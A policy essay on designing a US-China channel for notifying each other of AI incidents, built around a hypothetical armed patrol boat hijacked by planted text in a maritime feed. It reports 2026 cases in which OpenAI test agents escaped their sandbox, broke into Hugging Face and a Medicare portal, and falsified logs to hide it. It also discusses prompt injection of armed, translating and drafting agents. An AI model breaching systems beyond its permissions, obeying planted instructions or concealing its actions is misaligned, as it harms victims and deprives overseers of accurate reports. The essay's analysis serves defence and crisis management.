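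Separate links between pairs of states avoid this, but their number grows quickly. Two states need one link, five need ten and twenty need 190. A common format makes this manageable because a state can send the same kind of notice to any partner. Karson and Koh suggest building their template from existing public schemes, including a common reporting framework for AI incidents from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. China and the United States could then start alone, and other governments could adopt the same form without waiting for an invitation.

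### Voluntary or binding

Karson and Koh would make the channel voluntary and limit it to communication. They prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like regulation. A voluntary channel is also more politically realistic than a binding duty to report. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump declares that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and a binding duty would look much like that.

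State B can infer less from silence when notification is voluntary than when it is a binding duty. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that State B initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an attack was deliberate. Under a voluntary channel, an innocent State A stays silent 40 times in 100, out of embarrassment or caution, and a guilty one 50 times. Silence should then raise State B's suspicion only to about 56%. Under a binding duty, an innocent State A might stay silent 5 times in 100 and a guilty one 25 times, since the guilty would often send a false notice to seem compliant. Silence would then raise the suspicion to about 83%.

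A notice would reassure State B about equally under either rule, leaving its suspicion at roughly 45%. A binding duty mainly pushes innocent states to send notices. The drawback is that an honest state with slow operators will look guilty when it misses the deadline.

A promise to report the few named effects, with all other reports voluntary, would provide most of the benefit. It wouldn't have to be a treaty, because if both governments published the same list, each could hold the other to it. Karson and Koh, however, want formal recognition and provisions for renewal, which would at least require someone to decide periodically whether the channel should continue.

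### Engineers on duty, and something for them to do

Triolo expects the channel to need "some technical staff dedicated to this function", either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. An engineer at State B's end would know to ask whether other boats were using the same feed and whether State A's order to stop had reached all of them, which a diplomat might not think to ask before morning.

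The channel would need only a small staff. A week has 168 hours, so filling one position around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping an engineer and a duty officer who reads the other side's language on shift at all times would take about ten people in each country.

People should be the first to read incoming notices. If State A quotes the suspicious text as evidence and the receiving office uses an AI agent to translate or sort notices, the text may manipulate that agent too.

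A staff of ten will lose its skills without regular work, and the small number of cyber notices at the American risk reduction centre shows how rare real incidents can be. Karson and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the channel ready, and Godek and Elmgren's proposal includes routine sharing of information on risks, incidents and domestic rules. The risk reduction centres get their daily traffic from arms control treaties, which an AI channel lacks, so its founders have to create routine exchanges themselves.

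Incidents that are already public are the safest material to start with. Each side could send a short account of one in the agreed format, and the other could reply with questions. They could practise on a 2026 incident in which, according to VOA's summary of Reuters reporting, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Later, the two sides could give each other advance notice of exercises with uncrewed boats. Triolo warns that the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information, which is another reason to begin with public incidents.

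Drills should include awkward cases. One would use a practice notice that gives no cause for the incident, to test whether the receiving officer accepts it or sends it back for completion. Another would introduce evidence on the second day that seems to implicate the receiving government, to test whether the engineers keep talking.

### Would China demand something in return?

The American worry that Karson and Koh take most seriously is that China will ask for concessions in exchange for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. The 2024 talks in Switzerland lend this worry some support. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials, for their part, see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

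Karson and Koh reply that the best protection is for both governments to fear roughly the same things, because then neither will use the channel as leverage. They see signs of shared fears in Xi's warning about "technological loss of control" and in a 2025 Chinese emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

Later events partly support the reply. Washington tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, and three days later Xi still called for closer communication on AI risks. But UDN reports that China's commerce ministry renewed the complaint on 1 December, accusing the United States of trying to suppress Chinese AI with those same rules. As long as the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, AI risks and chip controls will be discussed together.

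Shared fear can also fade. In May an American think-tank expert told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, and four months later the presidents agreed to hold them. Opinion that changes this quickly can change back. The channel will be safer if it requires little from either country and serves both equally. It would then be a poor bargaining chip, since China gains nothing by withholding a warning system that it may need itself the following week.

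### What governments don't hear from their own companies

Triolo argues that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. On this view, a channel built today would see little use, because governments can't share incidents they haven't been told about.

Karson and Koh accept that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that gaps could cause confusion. But they argue that waiting for mature systems could take too long, because risks are growing quickly and negotiations are slow. CAISI already has a mandate to write standards for responding to AI incidents, and that work can proceed alongside negotiations.

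Their reply is persuasive, but a concern about trust remains. If China sees an American company's agent in its networks and hears nothing from Washington, it may conclude that Washington is hiding something, when in fact the company hasn't told anyone. An unused channel could then be worse than none, because silence could be mistaken for concealment. Each government should tell the other at the outset which companies and agencies have to report to it, and how fast. If domestic companies have three days to report an incident, for instance, the other government would know not to read anything into silence during that time.

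Even a strict law can only make a company report what it knows. Agents that falsify their logs, as those at Hugging Face tried to do, may hide an attack from their own developer for a while. The attacked state may well notice first, so the channel should carry questions as well as admissions. A state could then ask "Is this agent yours?" without accusing anyone.

State A's boats belong to its navy, so a law about companies wouldn't apply to them. State A needs a standing order that whoever stops an armed agent must phone the duty office before looking for the cause. In the scenario, that call would have been made at 02:16, about 44 minutes before anyone found the suspicious text.

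## Deciding whether and when to notify

When the call comes in at 02:16, State A's duty office knows that a boat has fired on a foreign ship and that the operators have stopped the agent. Before sending a warning, the office has to confirm that the boat was State A's, find out who may authorise the warning and choose who should get it. It also has to decide whether to wait until it knows more.

Two incidents from 2026 show how slowly these steps can go. In both, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into someone else's computers. Neither was military or adversary-induced, because the agents were only looking for answers to tasks OpenAI had set them. But OpenAI had to work out what its own agents had done and then tell the victim, as State A would, and the dates are public.

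### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and tried to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks were ones no model had ever solved, and agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They reached the internet through flaws in the software that supplied them with code packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

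OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, staff saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the package software, so they rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

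Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems led responders to stored files containing Hugging Face passwords and keys. When OpenAI asked about them on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI needed the victim's help to make the connection, which it did nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended.

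### Telling Canberra about the Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered it in a review it began only after the Hugging Face attack.

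Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. A review covered "billions" of agent runs. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said it had spent the time between those dates "validating and investigating the facts".

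The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. They saw the message after almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

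| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI connects the break-in to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |

Most of the 84-day delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI knew about the incident, but at least 29 days came afterwards. Government agencies can also be slow to notify. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of Services Australia, the agency that received OpenAI's email. The agency had taken 50 days or more to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of 165 data breaches.

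### Detecting the act and stopping the agent

An agent can break into a foreign network without the agent's owner or the victim noticing, whereas a gunshot at sea is hard to miss. The owner therefore needs a record, searchable within minutes, of what each agent did, to which target and when. If State B asks at 02:20 whether an agent belongs to State A, a review like the one that uncovered the Medicare breach would produce an answer weeks too late.

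Someone must also act on the alerts. On 27 June OpenAI received an alert and correctly linked it to the test, but let the test continue. Under its new procedure, monitoring software should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity, whereas in June the default was to let it continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, but it is plausible given how many signs there were.

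Those time limits are far too long for an armed boat, whose operators should stop it first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI's log for 19 July shows the risk of delay. The alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, and in between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets.

Stopping one agent may not be enough. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work by the family of models behind most of the attack, then found another version of the model six days later. State A needs a single command that stops every boat running the same software or reading the same feed. State A should also keep the agent switched off, because an agent that restarts may read the same planted input and fire again. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, advises against restarting a blocked task automatically and recommends preserving the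 records of what the agent did.

### Confirming whose agent it was

State A can compare the survey ship's reported position with the boat's own track and check whether the boat's gun fired. But after an attack on a network, the owner and the victim may each hold only part of the evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. The owner then has to contact the victim before it is sure what happened.

A government that runs many agents should also check their records whenever another country reports an unexplained attack. On 17 July OpenAI asked whether it was one of the victims. If it had searched its own agents' traffic for connections to Hugging Face that day, it might have found the answer three days sooner.

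### Who may authorise the message

The first people to handle an incident may unintentionally decide, by how they classify it, whether outsiders ever hear about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and followed the usual steps for one. It classed a separate episode involving a wiki as misalignment, meaning that a model had behaved in a way its developers did not intend. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about that episode for weeks without disclosing it. State A's navy might similarly call the shot a weapons fault and handle it internally. The rule on who may send a notice should therefore depend on what happened to the other country, whatever label State A gives the incident.

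The four claims in State A's explanation also need different levels of authority:

| Claim | When State A might know it | Who could authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was ours | Within minutes | Duty officer |
| It has been stopped | Within minutes for one boat, longer for the fleet | Duty officer |
| No one ordered this | After the navy has questioned its chain of command | Defence minister |
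| Someone else caused it | After days or weeks, if ever | Head of government |

The duty officer could send the claims about ownership and stopping unless a named superior objected within, say, ten minutes. A sleeping minister would then delay the message by ten minutes rather than until morning. A junior officer might admit to something that State A did not do, but checking the boat's track and gun first makes this unlikely, and State A could still correct the mistake. OpenAI now plans to settle in advance who decides to pause an agent and who coordinates notices to those affected.

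### Whom to tell

State A should alert its own forces before it notifies State B. If State B fires back at another patrol boat, a nearby captain who hasn't heard about the first shot may think State B started the fight. The duty office should tell him to hold his fire while it prepares the message to State B.

The AI's owner should notify State B even if the damage looks slight, because the owner may have misjudged the harm and State B is better placed to check. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), OpenAI warned American agencies about agents that had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, although the incidents did not appear to have disclosed any non-public information. The message has to reach someone who can act on it, which a public inbox does not ensure.

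Any of State A's allies with ships nearby need to know about the shot, so that they don't mistake it for the start of an operation they should join. Other states also need to know because they may have put their forces on alert, especially any that have promised to defend State B. In 1967 the United States told the Soviet Union why American aircraft were heading towards Egypt, although the Soviet Union had no part in the attack on USS Liberty. Such states need to know only that a boat fired, that State A has stopped it and that State A is in touch with State B. They don't need to know about the suspicious text, which one of them may have written.

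After 03:00, State A also has to consider everyone else who reads the maritime-notice feed. Another country's agent, including one of State B's, could obey the same text. State A could ask the feed's operator, without explaining why, to check all recent notices.

### Reporting the act before its cause

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably involved. It published a full account of why the agents had acted as they did 37 days later, on 26 August. Hugging Face could tell from the first notice whom to contact and whose records to compare with its own, even without understanding the agents' training.

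METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, contributed to an outside review published the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that basic facts could be released sooner if the initial investigation were narrow. It says investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff to find the root cause. State A could not do all of that before morning, and it would be very unlikely to let State B do it.

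Even the basic facts can change. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that one or two agents were originally thought to be involved, but METR found about 700. An early account of the role of Modal, a cloud computing company, also needed correcting. Fortune (2026) explains that the agents had used an opening left by one of Modal's customers and had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. State A should therefore leave estimates of the extent out of its initial notification, which it sends before it knows the cause.

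State B's decision at 02:30 about the other boats depends on whether they are still dangerous, and hardly at all on who wrote a line of text.

If State A leaves the cause out of its first notice and mentions manipulation a week later, State B may suspect that State A invented the story in the meantime. State A can reduce this risk by saying in that first notice that it has not ruled out outside interference.

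### Reasons to wait

Not knowing the cause is the weakest reason to delay, because a state can give notice of the act without identifying its cause. In the scenario, State A would gain only a suspicion about the cause by waiting until 03:00.

Legal liability is a more serious worry. WBOI reports that the Australian inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime, so admitting an incident can have legal consequences. But the inquiry is about the break-in, and the late notice gave Prime Minister Anthony Albanese a second grievance. State B saw the boat open fire, so State A gains very little protection by not admitting that it owns the boat. The two governments could also agree beforehand that sending a notice does not mean accepting legal responsibility.

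The argument from liability is stronger when the victim might never find out. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will also cover why government systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI might have avoided all of this by saying nothing. A state that stayed silent in the same position would be betting that the victim never discovers both the attack and the state's failure to disclose it.

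State A may also fear exposing a weakness, since a rival that learns how to hijack one patrol boat may try to hijack the others. But the first message need not describe the method. On 6 July, the day after responders found that agents had taken control, OpenAI gave details of the flaw in the package software to JFrog, which makes it. The notifier can give the details privately to the people who have to fix the weakness, and tell the victim what happened. State A should also disconnect its boats from the feed before it mentions the feed to anyone.

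A notice might help whoever planted the text by confirming that the trick worked and showing how quickly State A caught it. But when a boat fires on a ship, the manipulator can probably learn that much from radar or the news. The manipulator doesn't know whether State A has found the text, and State A can keep that to itself for the first few hours. If the manipulator wanted the two countries to fight, silence would help it far more than a notice would.

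Deciding whether to notify is hardest if State B is the culprit. In that case, telling State B that the boat was State A's and that the agent has stopped would reveal almost nothing, since State B saw the boat fire and can watch the other boats. If State B is innocent, it urgently needs the same message, so State A can send it without first deciding whether State B is guilty. The main risk is that a guilty State B publishes the admission as a pretext for retaliation. But State B already has a damaged ship to show the world, and a report from State A within half an hour of the incident would make it harder for State B to claim that the attack was deliberate.

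### What a notice is worth

A hypothetical example shows how State A could weigh these factors. Suppose escalation would do State A 1,000 units of harm, and the chance of escalation is 10% if State A stays silent and 6% if it sends a notice. Disclosure would do 15 units of harm through embarrassment, compensation and lost secrets.

The notice reduces the chance of escalation by 4 percentage points. Four per cent of 1,000 is 40, so State A gains 40 units and gives up 15, for a net gain of 25. It would break even if the notice cut the chance by only 1.5 points, from 10% to 8.5%.

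Using the same figures, suppose the notice is worth 40 units at 02:30 and loses half its value every hour as State B becomes more likely to have already decided. By 03:00, when the operators find the text, the notice is worth about 28 units. By waiting, State A would have lost 12 units, almost as much as it would lose through disclosure, and gained only a suspicion. By about 03:55, the notice would be worth 15 units, and State A would only break even by sending it.

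The calculation leaves out what happens if State B later learns that State A knew and kept quiet, including how much less State B would believe the next notice. It therefore does not show that State A should say nothing after 03:55.

Nobody has measured the 4-point reduction, either. In the earlier made-up figures, State B's suspicion was 49% after the bare excuse "somebody tricked our agent" and 67% after silence. If the chance of escalation rose in proportion to suspicion, a 10% chance after silence would be about 7.3% after the excuse. That 2.7-point reduction is smaller than 4 points but still above break-even. Nearly all of the benefit comes from avoiding the suspicion that silence would cause, so the result depends on State B expecting to hear something.

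Notifying can even raise the risk of retaliation. Suppose State A's agent secretly damaged a network in State B, which does not know who did it. The chance that State B retaliates against State A might be 1% if State A says nothing and 3% if it confesses. Confessing would then leave State A 35 units worse off, 20 from the added risk and 15 from disclosure, so a selfish State A would keep quiet. But State B might then blame a third country and attack it, and State A's calculation leaves out that harm.

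A single figure for escalation also covers a wide range of outcomes. Most incidents would end in protests, but a very few might end in a war that did far more than 1,000 units of harm. If the figure for war is large enough, the decision to notify depends entirely on whether notice makes war slightly more or slightly less likely, and that effect is too small for anyone to estimate.

The losses and benefits also fall on different people. The navy would bear much of the 15-unit loss, in lost secrets and ended careers, while the whole country would share the 1,000-unit benefit. An admiral who weighed only the navy's losses could reasonably prefer to wait, so the navy alone should not be able to block the first message.

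## Writing and authenticating the first message

By 02:40 State A knows that the boat was its own, has stopped the agent and has told its forces to hold fire. Its duty officer now has to write a message that a stranger in State B can act on within minutes. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote in November 2026 that it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that an incident involving AI agents was not a deliberate attack. State A's officer can't give that assurance yet, because he hasn't heard from everyone with authority over the boats. But he can report facts that State B can check on its own radar.

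### Ten fields

The first message needs ten fields:

1. the time of the act, in UTC, the world's reference clock
2. the place, as coordinates or a square on a chart that both sides hold
3. the system involved
4. the effect that the sender observed
5. whether the agent has stopped, and since when
6. any danger still present
7. what the sender is doing with its forces
8. what it asks the receiver to do, or not to do
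9. a named technical contact
10. the time of the next update

The officer should write "not known" where he has no answer, because State B can't tell whether a blank means ignorance or concealment. A letter from the chair of the UN's Open-Ended Working Group on cyber security, OEWG (2023), similarly proposed templates that list the technical data and the nature of the request but still let a state send a message when some information is missing.

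The request to the receiver is the hardest field to write. A demand that State B stand down its fleet would need a State B minister's approval and might look like a trick. State B gives up almost nothing if it is asked only to stay three miles from five particular boats, and a captain can agree to that himself.

The technical contact should be an engineer who knows the boats. PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* describes a 2022 Russian proposal that each state name both a diplomatic and a technical contact for cyber incidents. The message should give the engineer's name but no telephone number, since a forger could insert their own number. State B should already have the engineer's number on a list.

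The officer can include two of the four claims at once: "the agent was ours" and "it has been stopped". The other two have to wait. He can't yet say "no one ordered this", but he can say that his own office gave no order to fire and knows of none. Every first message should also carry the same sentence in place of "someone else caused it": "We do not know the cause and have not ruled out outside interference." If the wording never varies, State B can't read an accusation into it.

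### The 1986 convention and the OECD framework

No ready-made form exists for reporting a suspected adversary-induced AI action. Even for ordinary cyber incidents, governments have yet to agree on a standard template, although the UN's disarmament office circulated an example in March 2025 (Dominioni, 2026, *Confidence-building measures*). Two other documents cover some of what such a form would need.

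After the Chernobyl reactor disaster of April 1986, governments negotiated a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents. The United Nations Treaty Series (1986) records that Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway signed it definitively on 26 September, the day it opened for signature. Three such signatures were enough to bring the convention into force 30 days later.

*1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) divides the warning into two stages. A state must "forthwith" report the kind of accident, its time and its exact location to the countries that radiation may reach. It must then "promptly" send them the fuller data it has at the time, and add to the data at appropriate intervals. It must also answer their questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. An agreement on AI incidents could copy all of these requirements.

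*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD framework, a form for reporting AI incidents of every kind. The form has 29 criteria, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing schemes. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

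| Field | 1986 convention | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Required at once | Date only, optional |
| Place | Exact location, where appropriate | Country only, optional |
| System involved | Facility or activity, in the second stage | Name and version, optional |
| Observed effect | Nature of the accident at once, details later | Description, severity and harm type, mandatory |
| Whether the agent has stopped | End of the emergency, in later updates | Optional, under "actions taken" |
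| Danger still present | Foreseeable development | No field |
| Sender's forces | Protective measures only | No field |
| Requests to the receiver | No field | No field |
| Technical contact | On a list exchanged beforehand, always available | Submitter's details, including email |
| Next update | "At appropriate intervals" | No field |

The details that the convention requires in a notification do not include military movements or requests, because nobody mistakes a reactor leak for an act of war. They do include the "assumed or established cause", which would be risky to report in an AI incident. By 03:00, State A would assume that somebody had planted the text, and reporting that would be an accusation, whereas wrongly blaming a reactor valve would not.

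The OECD framework is much less suitable for an emergency. State A could leave out when and where its boat fired, but would have to supply supporting material before it had any ready to share. The form has no category for manipulation by an outsider, so State A would have to choose "other" or a category that combines overreliance with intentional misuse. The form also has an optional field for steps to reproduce the incident, which would amount to instructions for hijacking the other boats.

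Perset and colleagues wanted to help policymakers learn from incidents across countries, so these are gaps only when the OECD framework is used for a first message. They also let others make more criteria mandatory. Karson and Koh suggest drawing on this framework, the AI Incident Database and an AI harm framework from CSET, an American research centre, for a US-China template. The OECD framework would suit the written report that State A sends days later, but the convention's two stages are a better model for the first night.

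The two sides also need to decide who else may see a notice. The convention lets a receiving state use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence. Digital Watch's *Working paper puts forth initial proposals* describes a stricter rule for cyber contacts, under which both sides must consent before either shares information with a third party. State B might need to warn an ally's ship within minutes, so it should be free to share the warning and the boats' positions. The stricter rule makes more sense for technical details.

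### The message at 02:40

State A's message might read as follows. The names, positions and boat numbers are invented.

> **Notice 1, State A to State B, 02:40 UTC**
>
> 1. Time: 02:10.
> 2. Place: chart square K7, north-east corner.
> 3. System: our uncrewed patrol boat 3. An AI system was directing this boat and boats 1, 2, 4 and 5.
> 4. Effect: boat 3 fired one shot at your survey ship. Damage and injuries not known.
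> 5. Stopped: operators switched off the AI system at 02:16. All five boats confirmed by 02:24 that they had stopped. People now control them.
> 6. Danger: the five boats still carry ammunition, but operators have locked the guns. Six other patrol boats, in square K9, use a separate AI system and are operating normally.
> 7. Our forces: our crewed ships have orders to hold fire and stay 10 nautical miles from your survey ship. At 03:00 operators will steer the five boats south-west at 8 knots.
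> 8. Requests: please hold fire on the five boats while they leave, and stay 3 nautical miles from them. Tell us at once if one turns back. Tell us if you need medical help.
> 9. Technical contact: Commander Oster, engineer. Use the number on your list.
> 10. Next update: 04:00, or at once if any boat fires or moves unexpectedly.
>
> We do not know the cause and have not ruled out outside interference. This office gave no order to fire and knows of none.
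>
> Captain Dahl, duty officer

The message avoids the word "agent", which could suggest a spy. Field 5 gives separate times for the AI agent and the boats because they may not stop together. Field 7 contains a prediction that State B can test, with twenty minutes' notice. If the five boats turn south-west at 03:00 as predicted, State B has some reason to believe the rest of the message, but if they don't, it has reason to worry.

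The message contains no apology. An apology would do no harm, but State A could offer one whether or not it was sincere, so it shouldn't delay the message while a minister approves one.

### The correction at 04:00

When the operators find the suspicious text at 03:00, they check what else reads the maritime-notice feed. The six boats in square K9 also read it, so the statement that they were "operating normally" was too confident. The operators stop the six boats and disconnect the whole fleet from the feed. If one of the six had failed to stop, State A would have had to warn State B immediately. Because all six stop, the correction can wait for the promised update.

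> **Notice 2, State A to State B, 04:00 UTC. Corrects field 6 of notice 1.**
>
> - Correction: notice 1 said that six patrol boats in square K9 were operating normally. They may not have been safe, because they read the same outside information as boat 3. Operators stopped them at 03:05, and all six confirmed by 03:11.
> - New information: at 03:00 we found an unexpected text in a public feed of maritime notices. We do not know whether it caused the shot, who wrote it or whether it is a genuine notice. We are not accusing anyone.
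> - Orders: the squadron commander and both watch officers say that they gave no order to fire. The defence ministry is still questioning others.
> - Movements: the five boats left at 03:00 as planned. The six boats in K9 will stay where they are.
> - Request: if any AI system of yours acts on public maritime notices, please have a person check them first.
> - Evidence: we have saved the text and attach a fingerprint of the file.
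> - Next update: 08:00.
>
> Captain Dahl, duty officer

The correction repeats the earlier statement before replacing it, so State B doesn't have to compare two messages to find the change. It also identifies who denied giving the order, so if a watch officer turns out to have lied, State A will still have reported truthfully what he said.

Mentioning the feed may reveal to the author that State A has found the text. State A could correct field 6 without giving the reason. But State B's agents may be reading the same text, and a second shooting, by State B's boats, would be far worse than losing a few hours' advantage over the author.

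Notice 2 does not quote the text, in case an AI system on the receiving end reads the notice. The attached fingerprint is a hash commitment, which State A sends now so that it can later show that the file hasn't changed.

### Two faulty versions

Suppose that an angry minister takes over at 03:05 and sends this instead:

> State C's intelligence service hijacked one of our patrol boats tonight by planting false orders in a maritime feed. State A did not order this attack and bears no responsibility for it. The situation is under control. We call on State B to join us in condemning State C.

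The minister doesn't know whether the text caused the shot or whether State C wrote it. If he makes either claim and is wrong, State B will doubt the true parts of his message too. Meanwhile, State B might raise its alert level against State C, which would then have to explain itself to two hostile neighbours.

The accusation also takes the place of useful information. State B's captain can't tell from "under control" which boats have stopped or which way they will move. A channel that carried such messages might not last long. Dominioni reports that some governments objected to using the UN's directory of cyber contacts to make political assessments of other states' actions.

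A cautious lawyer might send the opposite kind of message at 02:40:

> State A regrets an incident involving one of its vessels early this morning. Our authorities are looking into the matter and have taken all appropriate measures. We urge restraint and will provide more information in due course.

The captain can't act on this message, even if every word of it is true. He doesn't know whether the gun is loaded, whether "restraint" means holding fire or leaving, or how long to wait before assuming the worst. The lawyer has avoided admitting anything except ownership of the vessel, which State B could see for itself.

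### How State B knows that the message is real

State B should check the message in several ways, because each check can fail.

One way to authenticate the message is with a digital signature, a code that State A's device computes from the message and a secret key. State B checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a single digit of the message, the check fails, and nobody without the secret key can produce a valid code for the altered version. The public key needn't be secret, but State B must be certain it belongs to State A. The two governments should therefore exchange keys in person beforehand, as Washington and Moscow did with their code tapes in 1963. Each message also needs a serial number and a time inside the signed text, or a forger could resend an old notice as new.

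The device that holds the secret key should not be on any network that an AI agent can reach. The OpenAI agents that read stored passwords and keys in July 2026 could easily have read a key kept on an ordinary office computer.

State B's officer should also call back on a second link, using the number on his list, and ask Captain Dahl to read out the serial number and two of the fields. This takes a few minutes if someone is always on duty.

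The second link helps only if it is separate from the first. Suppose a forger has a 5% chance of stealing the key and a 5% chance of taking over the telephone line. If these events are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If the key and the line both depend on one computer in the duty office, a single break-in gives the forger both, and the chance of both stays near 5%.

Officers can still authenticate each other with code words when the computers aren't working. Each side holds a sealed, numbered list of the other's words. State B's officer reads out a number, Captain Dahl answers with the word beside it, and both cross out that word. Dahl must challenge the caller in the same way, or a forger could ring him, pretend to be State B and collect words to use later. The lists can include a word that means "someone is forcing me to say this".

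A named person should send every notice and answer the call-back, mainly because a hijacked agent with access to the channel could send false notices with a valid signature. AI can also imitate voices well, so a familiar voice alone is weak evidence of who is calling. The two presidents' understanding on military AI covers decisions rather than messages, so the channel's rules should separately require a human sender.

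The UN's contact directory offers much less protection. Dominioni explains that its test messages are emails asking for confirmation within 24 hours. A reply shows that somebody reads the inbox but doesn't identify them, and State B can't wait a day for one. The OEWG letter also proposed verifying the directory's details every six months, so an officer who changed jobs the day after a check could stay on the list for half a year. The 1986 convention requires states to report such changes promptly.

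Even with perfect checks, State B learns only that State A sent the message, not whether it is true. A government that ordered the attack can sign a false notice and confirm it by telephone. But the signature makes lying slightly riskier, because State B can show the signed notice to other countries and State A can't easily disown it.

### When the manipulator also forges notices

Whoever planted the text knows roughly when the boat will fire, and so when State B will expect a message. At 02:30, ten minutes before the real notice, State B might receive this:

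> All our boats have stopped and are safe. Your survey ship may approach boat 3 to inspect it.

If the survey ship approached and a boat fired again, State B would probably not believe the real notice at 02:40. The forger could also announce that State A had ordered the shot, cancel a genuine notice, or send State A a false reply threatening retaliation.

State B can immediately follow a notice that asks it to be more careful, but to protect itself it should wait for the call-back before following one that asks it to lower its guard. When it receives the real message, it can therefore stay three miles from the boats at once, but it keeps its usual right to defend itself until Captain Dahl has answered the telephone and the request to hold fire can be followed. A forger could still send false warnings to keep ships out of an area, but that would usually delay State B's ships by some hours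 rather than get people killed.

If two notices conflict and both carry valid signatures, someone has probably stolen a signing key. The two sides should then rely on code words and call-backs until they have exchanged new keys in person. A government that regrets sending a genuine notice may also claim that a thief sent it, and after the incidents of 2026, nobody could dismiss that claim without considering it.

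An adversary may find it easier to block messages than to forge them. Serial numbers and a promised time for the next update help the recipient notice missing messages. If State B receives notice 3 without notice 2, or hears nothing at the promised time of 04:00, it knows something is wrong and can ring State A.

The adversary could also bury the real notice under hundreds of fakes. A program that doesn't use AI can check signatures and put the verified notices first. Someone still has to read the rest, because a country that has never exchanged keys with State B may be sending a genuine warning.

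### Machine translation and AI-drafted text

Small errors in translation could change what State B does. Chinese verbs have no tenses, so a careless translation could turn "we are stopping the boats" into "we have stopped the boats". The usual Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so a "safety incident" could become a "security incident", which sounds much more like an attack. Machine translation handles most such sentences well, but a mistake in a fluent translation is hard to spot for a reader who doesn't know the original language.

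The best protection against mistranslation is to translate the fields and common phrases before any incident, as the nuclear risk reduction centres do with their preset formats. The officer then chooses "stopped", "stopping" or "not stopped" from a list, so these entries need no machine translation. A person should check the translation of any free text, and State B should also receive the original. The 1986 convention has six equally authentic language versions, which its drafters had time to compare. An urgent message leaves no time for that, so only the version in the sender's language should be authoritative.

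Agreeing on terms may be hard. Dominioni recounts that when some governments proposed a shared glossary of cyber terms at the UN, others objected that it would take too long and fail. The governments settled for sharing their national views on what the terms meant. Agreement is much easier for two governments that need only a few dozen words for one form.

An AI system that drafts the notice creates different risks. It may invent a plausible position when the operator gave none, or change "we have not ruled out" to "we believe" because it reads better. The worst case is a drafting system that summarises the boat's records, because those records contain the planted text, which could include an instruction to report that every boat is safe. State A would then send a false notice with a valid signature from an honest officer.

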